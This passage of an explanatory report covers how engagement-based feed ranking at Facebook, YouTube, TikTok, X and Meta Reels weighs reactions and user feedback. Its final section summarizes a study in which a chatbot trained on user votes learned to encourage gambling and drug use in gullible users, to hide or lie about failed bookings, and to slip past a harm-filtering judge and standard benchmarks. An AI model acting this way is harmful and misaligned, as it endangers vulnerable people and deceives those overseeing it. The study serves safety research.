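where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of each kind of interaction and $w_k$ is its weight. A 1% chance of a significant comment was worth 0.3 points, more than a 20% chance of a like. The real system used more than 10,000 signals, along with separate boosts and penalties.

### How publishers and parties responded

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook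 researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern at other popular publishers.

Political parties described a similar pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

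Outside data supports only part of the Polish account. The analyst Dominik Batorski examined the parties' public posts for a Washington Post report (Stars and Stripes, 2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seemed to have turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, while much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere. The far-right Confederation party had no complaints about the ranking. Its social media chief called the ranking a "hate algorithm" but thought the party was good at emotional messages.

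Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports a 2019 finding that angry reactions were much more frequent on false or low-quality posts about politics and health. Angry reactions were rare overall, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 2 billion points to the likes' 63 billion, so their weight mattered mainly for posts that attracted a lot of them.

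In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. They did find posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, as Facebook had hoped. Meanwhile, the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved, and comments fell more slowly than before, so a company that looked only at activity would have judged the change a success.

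### Facebook's reply and the limits of the leak

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and political parties had noticed. Facebook also said that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had already been counting likes, comments and shares, and that it had tested several versions before launch.

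The internal evidence comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied before leaving Facebook in 2021. According to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, the collection contains more than 1,300 documents. Haugen chose what to copy. The collection mixes research reports with proposals and employees' comments, so a striking sentence may be one person's opinion. Zuckerberg complained that critics were using the documents selectively to paint a false picture. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Washington Post for emphasizing the anger reaction when Facebook had given all five new reactions the same extra weight.

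These are good reasons to be careful about motives and the size of the effects, but they cast less doubt on the weights themselves, which several news organizations reported from the documents. The staff who described the problems were writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to make their employer look bad. The parties' statements are weaker evidence, because a party that runs nasty campaigns has good reason to blame Facebook.

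### Correcting the weights

Facebook made its first correction in 2018, when it reduced every emoji reaction from five points to four. In April 2019 it added a penalty for posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but Merrill and Oremus could not establish how the company used the penalty or whether it worked.

Penalties did not work on posts with extremely high scores. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

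From July 2019, staff discussed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. A later version of the proposal kept "love" and "sad" at four points because they appeared less often on harmful posts. Employees disagreed about whether Facebook should treat some emotions as worth less than others. One pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The company dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. When staff raised the idea again later that year, the company left the weights unchanged and did not adopt a suggestion to remove the angry button.

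In 2020 further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut all reactions to 1.5 points, then in September set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. It also stopped counting single-character comments. People had used these comments, worth 15 points each, to push posts up the feed. A planning document from July shows that staff had asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly.

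After Facebook set the weight of the anger reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large these reductions were. If the other weights stayed the same, the school dispute in the example above would still outscore the puppy photo, 291 to 240, because the dispute's comments would still earn 30 points each.

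The problems with reshares were harder to fix. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had traveled beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, giving it less influence on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

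Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other topics. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not want to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company would therefore judge a correction to MSI partly by how much it lowered MSI.

Limiting the fix to certain topics had another drawback, because software first had to recognize which posts were political. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal document, acknowledges that this software missed many political posts in countries where the company feared violence. Staff therefore planned to remove the downstream prediction for all posts in those countries in a month-long test. The narrower fix probably protected these countries less than it protected places where the software worked well.

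In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, explained that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. Facebook staff had been making a similar argument since 2019.

### What the company could and could not control

Facebook could always change its feed's weights. When it delayed a correction or limited it to a few topics, it was weighing the harms its staff had described against other goals, including engagement. The choice was sometimes easier than managers feared. Removing the anger reaction's weight caused no measurable drop in activity, though managers thought that changing downstream MSI might cause one.

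The change's effects were harder to foresee. One employee warned that rewarding emoji reactions could favor controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. Facebook also tested three strengths of the new formula on some of its users before launch. But such a test can only show how people react to a new ordering of existing posts. A publisher has no reason to rewrite its headlines for a small group of test users, and may not know the test is happening. Once the formula applied to everyone, publishers gained by rewriting their headlines. Even a careful A/B test would therefore have missed much of what the Polish and Spanish parties later described.

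Changing the weights back did not quickly undo that adaptation either. In October 2021, a year after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, Confederation's social media chief had noticed little effect.

### What later research found

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and examined posts from a sample of them. They used earlier trends to estimate what the political share of posts would have been without the 2018 change. The actual share was 15.5% higher than that estimate in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. These are relative increases, so the first would raise a 16% share to about 18.5%.

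The share of political posts rose because pages published fewer posts about everything else, while the number of political posts hardly changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts that started little discussion. However, they counted what pages published, not what Facebook showed users, so their figures fit better with pages posting less of the material that no longer reached anyone. That would also be adaptation, but not the kind the parties described. The study can't show whether political posts became nastier, and elections and the pandemic may have affected the trend.

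Other evidence on the 2018 change is mixed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) covers a study of local party pages in the United States. By the first half of 2019, shares of Republican posts had doubled relative to shares of Democratic ones, although Democrats posted more often. The researchers saw no similar jump in engagement on Twitter, but they could not establish the cause, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it was "implausible" that the ranking was responsible. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) examined 97 news organizations in six democracies and found that their negative posts on Facebook got less engagement than their other posts. This is evidence against the idea that bad news always gets more engagement. It is weaker evidence against Peretti's complaint, since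 a jokey list that starts a fight about race might not count as negative news.

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarizes three experiments that researchers ran with Meta around the 2020 election. Changing people's feeds for three months substantially altered what they saw and how much they used the platforms, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes.

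A later experiment on X did find an effect on feelings toward the opposing party. Researchers used a browser extension to show some people fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others more. The Decoder reports that among 1,256 users, the shift in feelings was about as large as the usual change in the United States over three years. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) adds that people who saw fewer such posts felt less angry and sad while using the feed, though this did not last beyond the experiment. They visited X about as often as everyone else.

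*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people across three platforms for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported more negative experiences on social media. The effect on X may have been larger because the change there was more targeted, singling out hostile political posts.

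All of these experiments changed the feeds of a limited number of people, while publishers and parties kept posting for everyone else. The experiments can therefore measure the effects of reordering existing posts, but not whether Facebook's ranking changed what the parties wrote, as the parties claim.

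## YouTube, X and Reels: what people click against what they say they want

The people who argued under BuzzFeed's posts may not have wanted to see more of them, but Facebook's formula gave the posts credit for every long comment. Other recommender systems also get conflicting feedback from a single user. Someone may watch a certain kind of video to the end, then click "not interested" on it or say in a survey that it isn't worth seeing. A user's stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The company running the feed decides how much weight to give it relative to what they watch.

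### Videos that people watch and reject

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Only about 29% of the sampled users had flagged any video by choosing "do not recommend" or "report". The researchers examined 7,601 of these users, who watched about the same fraction of a flagged video as of other videos. Kuaishou couldn't have worked out from viewing time alone which videos people objected to.

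Some of that viewing may not reflect enjoyment. People may watch an unpleasant video for a while before deciding to flag it, and it may keep playing while they look for the right menu.

Flags are also scarce. Among the users who flagged anything, more than 95% flagged fewer than one video in a hundred, and 60% fewer than one in a thousand. The median user watched 4,623 videos that month. At one flag per thousand videos, that user would have left four or five flags and thousands of records of viewing time.

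### How a ranking score weighs a rejection

Large feeds commonly rank posts as Facebook did, by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with negative weights for predicted rejections.

X has published the weights it uses to score posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, explains that the software makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, each second of viewing 0.004, and a report −234. The weights for likes and reports multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Some people have therefore been wrong to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

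The code also weights a "not interested" click at −43.2. Suppose X is choosing between two videos for a user who tends to stare at street fights. The predictions below are invented, and the example omits the other predictions and some later adjustments.

| Prediction | Weight | Street fight | Gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 each | 50 (+0.200) | 15 (+0.060) |
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 2% (+0.010) | 5% (+0.025) |
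| Chance of "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% (−0.043) | 0.01% (−0.004) |
| **Score** | | **0.167** | **0.081** |

The user now clicks "not interested" on the fight video, and the model doubles its predicted chance of rejection for the next one to 0.2%. This lowers the next fight video's score by another 0.043 points, about as much as 11 seconds of viewing would add. It still ranks first, with 0.124 points to the gardening video's 0.081. The predicted chance of rejection would have to roughly triple, from the original 0.1% to about 0.3%, before the gardening video came first. If the user keeps watching other fight videos to the end without rejecting them, the model will probably predict longer viewing and a lower chance of rejection, and the effect of the click will fade.

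X could change this result by making the weight more negative, or by training the model to respond more strongly to each rejection. Outsiders can see a change to the weight in the published code, but not a change to the training. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that releasing part of the code would make the algorithm clearer, partly because the Grok model's role in choosing posts was uncertain.

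### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether rejecting videos works on YouTube. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested" click, a "don't recommend channel" click, a request to remove the video from the volunteer's watch history, or, for the control group, nothing.

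The experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, each consisting of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended afterward. They called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The table combines the rates that Tubefilter (2022) reported with the reductions in *Does this button work?*, Mozilla's summary of the study.

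| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The 39% comes from a sample in which software had picked out many pairs that were likely to be similar, so it does not describe an ordinary YouTube feed. Mozilla used a model to estimate the rate across all pairs and got about 2.3% for the control group. The comparison between the buttons is more informative than the rates.

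YouTube rejected the study's conclusions. It said in a statement carried by 9to5Google that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The company also said the buttons act on a particular video or channel, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*. By that standard, many of the recommendations Mozilla counted as bad were not failures of the controls.

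Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods, conceded that one click perhaps should not suppress a topic forever, and that what volunteers watched later might have justified some recommendations. The volunteers went on using YouTube normally, so someone could have rejected one video about the war in Ukraine and then watched three others. Recommending a fifth would then have been a reasonable guess.

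YouTube's defense is weaker for "don't recommend channel", because the meaning of that button is fairly clear. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that videos from a rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group that used the button. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel through search, though Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain all the remaining recommendations.

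Mozilla also found that people reject more videos when it is easier to do so. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. Among volunteers other than the heaviest users of these controls, those with the button gave 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for those without it. Volunteers with the button did not watch significantly fewer videos. So rejections are scarce partly because of how companies design their menus.

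### Do the buttons work better now?

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), another audit from the same period, found almost the opposite order of effectiveness. In August 2022, automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "not interested", the weakest signal in Mozilla's test, worked best, removing 88% of the topic's homepage recommendations on average. None of the methods significantly reduced the recommendations shown beside a playing video.

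The automated accounts clicked repeatedly and did not go back to watching the topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could click once and then watch whatever they liked. This probably explains much of the difference. Many people also never click "not interested" at all. In a survey of 300 American adults, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that 44% did not know the button existed.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok to test what happens when someone starts watching again. They set up automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts so that they could treat accounts with the same history differently.

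In a first test on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. Skipping them cut their share to 16%, and clicking "not interested" cut it to 4.75%, about what an account with no history would see. The accounts that clicked did so after watching each video, so TikTok gave more weight to the rejection than to the viewing.

The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each topic. Marking videos "not interested" worked better than skipping them in three of the cooking runs, three of the fitness runs and four of the betting runs. In the other runs, skipping worked about as well.

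After 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching videos on the topic while their copies kept skipping or rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues recorded a relapse if the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its copy.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
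| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reported that unwanted topics returned within minutes once users stopped clicking ‘Not Interested’. But the accounts where this happened had also started watching every video on the topic again, which TikTok could reasonably have taken as a change of mind. That interpretation would harm someone who is trying to stop betting and gives in one evening.

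Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, argued that a button that doesn't work as promised is a deceptive design that breaks the European Union's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded when the article appeared. The audit gives this argument only limited support, because the researchers found no significant relapse in 10 of the 15 runs that used the button.

Mozilla's conclusion that "not interested" does very little therefore doesn't hold for TikTok in 2026, at least for someone who uses the button persistently. The volunteers' complaint that they had to keep rejecting the same things is more plausible. Kaplan and colleagues caution that real people may see weaker effects because they have more varied interests and less patience than automated accounts.

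### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Buttons record only the objections people bother to make. With a survey, researchers can ask users about every post, including those they would have scrolled past. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users this way in February 2023, before Twitter became X, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

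A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, as a chronological feed would have shown them. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, judging what emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

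The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings varied within the chronological feed. Differences of around 0.2 usually count as small and 0.8 as large.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
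| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings toward own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

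Milli and colleagues compared each person's feed with tweets from accounts that person followed, so they could rule out that users had just chosen to follow angry people. But they measured feelings toward opponents immediately after each tweet and could not tell whether the change lasted. The longer experiments around the 2020 election found that feed ranking had little lasting effect on political attitudes.

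The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, −1 if the participant did not, and 0 if the participant was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and fewer hostile political tweets.

Nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Giving users exactly what they ask for might therefore not help the people they disagree with.

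When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose those without hostility toward opponents instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more tweets from their own side. The improvement came from the researchers' rule rather than from users' ratings.

The study re-ranked only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's own system had picked roughly half of them. A real platform could search for polite tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. X's ranking has changed since the study, from ten kinds of predicted engagement in April 2023 to about sixty predictions in the more recent code.

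### How Meta uses surveys to rank Reels

A real service can't ask everyone about every video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company surveys a sample of people watching Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day it randomly chooses some viewing sessions and asks one question about a video the person has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

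This produces thousands of answers a day, a tiny number compared with the videos people watch. Meta extends them to everyone else in several steps:

1. It gives some answers more weight than others, to correct for the fact that some kinds of people are more likely to receive the survey or answer it.
2. It converts each answer to a simple yes or no, which reduces random variation.
3. It trains a small model to predict that yes or no. The inputs include predictions that Facebook's main ranking model already makes, along with information about the video and the viewer's behavior.
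4. It runs the small model for people who never answered, and adds the result to the formula that ranks their videos.

For example, the main model might predict that two people will each watch a video for 40 seconds, but that only one is likely to share it. Suppose surveyed viewers with similar predicted watch times usually said such videos matched their interests if they were likely to share them, and usually said the videos didn't match if they were unlikely to. The small model can then give the two people different scores without surveying either of them.

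Videos with a high score get what Meta calls a "modest boost", and those with a low score move down. Before this final ranking, a simpler model narrows the candidates to roughly 10 to 100 videos, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. A good survey score can't boost a video that this step has removed, so Meta also uses the survey predictions when it gathers candidates.

Meta previously used rules of thumb to infer people's interests. When these rules classed a video as a match, surveyed viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that viewers said matched their interests, up from 45.4%.

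In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. These are the company's own results, and the post doesn't give the starting levels, so it's hard to know how different the feed seemed to an ordinary user.

Meta's question about interests also misses part of the conflict. Gambling videos may match someone's interests even though that person wishes they would stop appearing. The same person might answer differently if asked whether the time was well spent. Meta found that following the survey answers increased engagement, so its test didn't show what the company would do if following them reduced engagement.

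Meta's results agree with earlier evidence from the industry. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop of company and academic experts, concluded that ranking with surveys about individual posts can keep more people using a service than ranking by engagement alone. It also found that ranking changes seldom have large effects on users' general satisfaction or well-being. A company may therefore have a good business reason to use surveys even if they do little to improve users' well-being.

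### Asking for a feed in words

A survey answer or a button click doesn't show the user's reason. Someone who rejects a video of a football injury may dislike blood, football or the narrator, and the system has to infer which, whereas a written request could specify it.

TikTok lets users block videos by keyword. Instagram went further in December 2025, when it began showing users the topics it had inferred for their Reels and letting them type what they wanted to see more or less of. Related research includes *Compass* (2026), which aims to keep adjusting a feed in line with the reflections people make while using it.

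A company can use a written request to filter out videos or only to raise or lower their scores, and the user may see the same text box either way. A filter removes every matching video, however long the user would have watched it. If the request only changes a video's score, predicted viewing time can outweigh it, as it outweighed the "not interested" click on the street fight.

A company also can't show that such a control works by asking whether people like it. In *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, people were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings did anything. An independent test has to examine the videos the feed shows. Kaplan and colleagues' method for auditing TikTok would suit this well. A researcher could set up two identical accounts, type a request for no betting videos into one, watch any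 that still appear on either account, and compare the feeds a week later. The TikTok audit covered watching, skipping and "not interested", but not keyword filters or written requests.

### Whose control is at issue?

When a feed keeps showing people what they have rejected, the users lack control, but the developer usually has it. YouTube chose not to let a click remove a whole topic. Its concern about echo chambers may be sincere, and it has some support, since Milli and colleagues got a one-sided feed from users' stated preferences. But the company still decided that its judgment, or its interest in viewing time, should override what a user has asked for.

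Developers have trouble telling what people want, because viewing time can be the same for welcome and unwelcome videos and few people click the feedback buttons. Meta's surveys give the company a measure that doesn't depend on viewing. They give users much less power than they give the company, because each answer helps train a model that affects everybody's feed, but users can't use their answers to order a particular change.

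De Toni and colleagues propose a method that would let a user or a company set a limit on unwanted videos. The system drops videos whose scores fall below a threshold and fills the gaps with videos that the user has already watched without flagging. To choose the threshold, the developer tries different values on records from $n$ users that it has set aside, and calculates $\hat R$, the average share of recommended videos that those users flagged. It picks the lowest threshold for which

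$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit. With 999 users and a limit of 1%, the average in the test can be at most about 0.9%, which leaves a small margin for error. If future users resemble the ones in the test, the expected share of flagged videos will then stay within the limit.

This is a firmer commitment than a button that lowers a score by an unknown amount. But the limit applies to the average, so some users could still see many more unwanted videos than others. It also counts only videos that people flag, so a company could meet it more easily by hiding the button in a menu, without improving anyone's feed.

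## An experiment with simulated users who reward different things

When a chatbot is trained on users' votes, a good average can also hide bad results for a few people, because the chatbot can give different people different answers to the same question. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In the main experiment, nearly all the users rewarded good advice, and a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as gambling or theft. The chatbot learned to give good advice to the first group and to encourage the harmful habits of the second.

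### The training loop

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each round of the experiment had four steps:

1. The chatbot talked with simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations.
2. A language model read each conversation from the user's point of view and predicted how the user would rate the chatbot's replies, from 1 to 10.
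3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations became thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth became thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each. The researchers left the others out of the training, since real users don't vote on most conversations either.
4. Training made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The retrained chatbot then started the next round.

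The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), only needs single answers marked good or bad, so it suits a live product better than standard RLHF, which needs comparisons between answers. The researchers repeated the loop until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings because a developer would probably have released that one.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

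In the first experiments, all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behavior.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A conversation that mentioned no errors, although the booking software always failed | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to avoid mentioning the failure |
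| Advice | A good experience after trying something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all conversations, though it behaved badly in some advice conversations and tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it began giving harmful replies, which became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

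The booking setting is the closest to an ordinary product, because customers can't usually see software fail behind the scenes. But the researchers made the deception easier to learn by stating in the chatbot's instructions that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it, and in the rating model's instructions that users didn't like errors.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

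Many people who tell a chatbot about an addiction would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded attempts to talk them out of the behavior. For conversations about overspending, for example, the researchers instructed the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while the others wanted it to tell them not to.

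The chatbot also received a note about each user, like the memories that some real chatbots store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while still treating everyone else properly. The researchers write in a post summarizing the study that reducing the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how often the chatbot harmed them.

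One example comes from a version trained with 10% gameable users. A restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine and exhausted, asked whether to take a small dose to get through the week. The researchers sent this message with two different notes about the user. When the note described the user as treating the chatbot's words as absolute truth, the chatbot told the user to take the dose. When the note described the user as open to other ways of managing stress, it advised against the drug and suggested exercise or meditation.

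### Why the majority's votes did not protect the minority

When a developer must give everyone the same answer, a large majority can outvote a minority, as in the example of the Pell Grants. A chatbot that can tell users apart can satisfy both groups at once. Suppose the two groups rate two kinds of answer like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Rating for encouragement | Rating for caution |
|---|---|---|
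| Gameable users (2%) | 9 | 3 |
| Other users (98%) | 2 | 8 |

The chatbot earns an average rating of 2.14 if it encourages everyone, 7.90 if it cautions everyone, and 8.02 if it encourages only the gameable users. The majority's votes stop it from encouraging everyone, but they don't affect how it answers the gameable users, because the majority never sees those answers.

More generally, if $p$ is the share of gameable users, the average rating is

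$$p\,r_G(a_G) + (1-p)\,r_N(a_N),$$

where $a_G$ and $a_N$ are the answers that gameable and other users receive, and $r_G$ and $r_N$ are the ratings they give. The chatbot can improve each part separately. A smaller $p$ reduces the gain from targeting gameable users, but doesn't change which answer they rate highest.

A smaller share leaves fewer examples to learn from, but the researchers argue in their post that the number of examples probably matters more than the share. A language model, for instance, can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. If a company collected a million votes, 2% would still be 20,000. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) supports this argument with evidence that just hundreds of votes from an attacker can measurably change a model, even when mixed with ordinary feedback.

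### How clear the cues have to be

The researchers also tested other ways of telling the groups apart, with half the users gameable. In one test, the only difference was that the notes linked gameable users with red and the others with blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than when the notes called users gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. The chatbot could therefore learn to single out gameable users from any consistent difference between the groups, without recognizing vulnerability.

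In another test, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by what users wrote later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Harmful behavior toward the others lowered its ratings, so the majority's votes do give the minority some protection when the groups are hard to distinguish.

That protection should be stronger when gameable users are rare. With the invented ratings above, encouragement gets a higher rating on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue has to be 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability to 50%. The notes in the 2% experiment were probably clear enough, since the researchers had them written to signal this difference. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could find such a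 small group from faint hints, though a long conversation may provide many hints to combine.

### Two remedies

The researchers first tried adding safety training to every round, using two public collections of human judgments about harmless and harmful answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when this material made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm. One likely reason is that it mostly covered ordinary conversations, in which the chatbot already behaved well, and included few conversations like those with the gameable users.

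They then had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions:

- The judge answered yes or no to a general question about harm.
- It checked the replies against a long list of principles.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything above 2.
- It answered the yes-or-no question, but the researchers used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

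Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best, and none solved the problem in all four settings.

In the therapy conversations, the judge recognized most of the harmful replies and eventually rejected almost all of the conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful replies. Among the conversations that passed, slightly more indulgent answers got higher ratings, and the researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from these to much worse ones. A developer would therefore need to remove unacceptable answers and also check which acceptable ones users prefer.

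In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The judge often missed this, even though its input showed that the software had failed and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The filter may have made the problem harder to discover, because a traveler who has decided not to go may never learn that the booking failed, while one with a false confirmation will eventually find out that there is no ticket.

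### What standard tests missed

The researchers tested their trained chatbots on three public benchmarks. Two measured sycophancy, such as whether a chatbot changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a wrong one, or praised a poem more when the user claimed to like it. The third measured how often the chatbots completed sentences with toxic language.

Most scores changed little, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. In the advice setting, the sycophancy score improved as the chatbot's behavior got worse. Adding safety training also improved the therapy chatbot's scores without making it much safer, so a developer who relied on the tests might have concluded that the training had worked.

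The harmful behavior carried over to topics not used in training, and the chatbot trained on advice even lied about bookings. But the public tests included no notes about gullible users, so nothing in them would prompt the chatbot trained on a 2% minority to behave differently.

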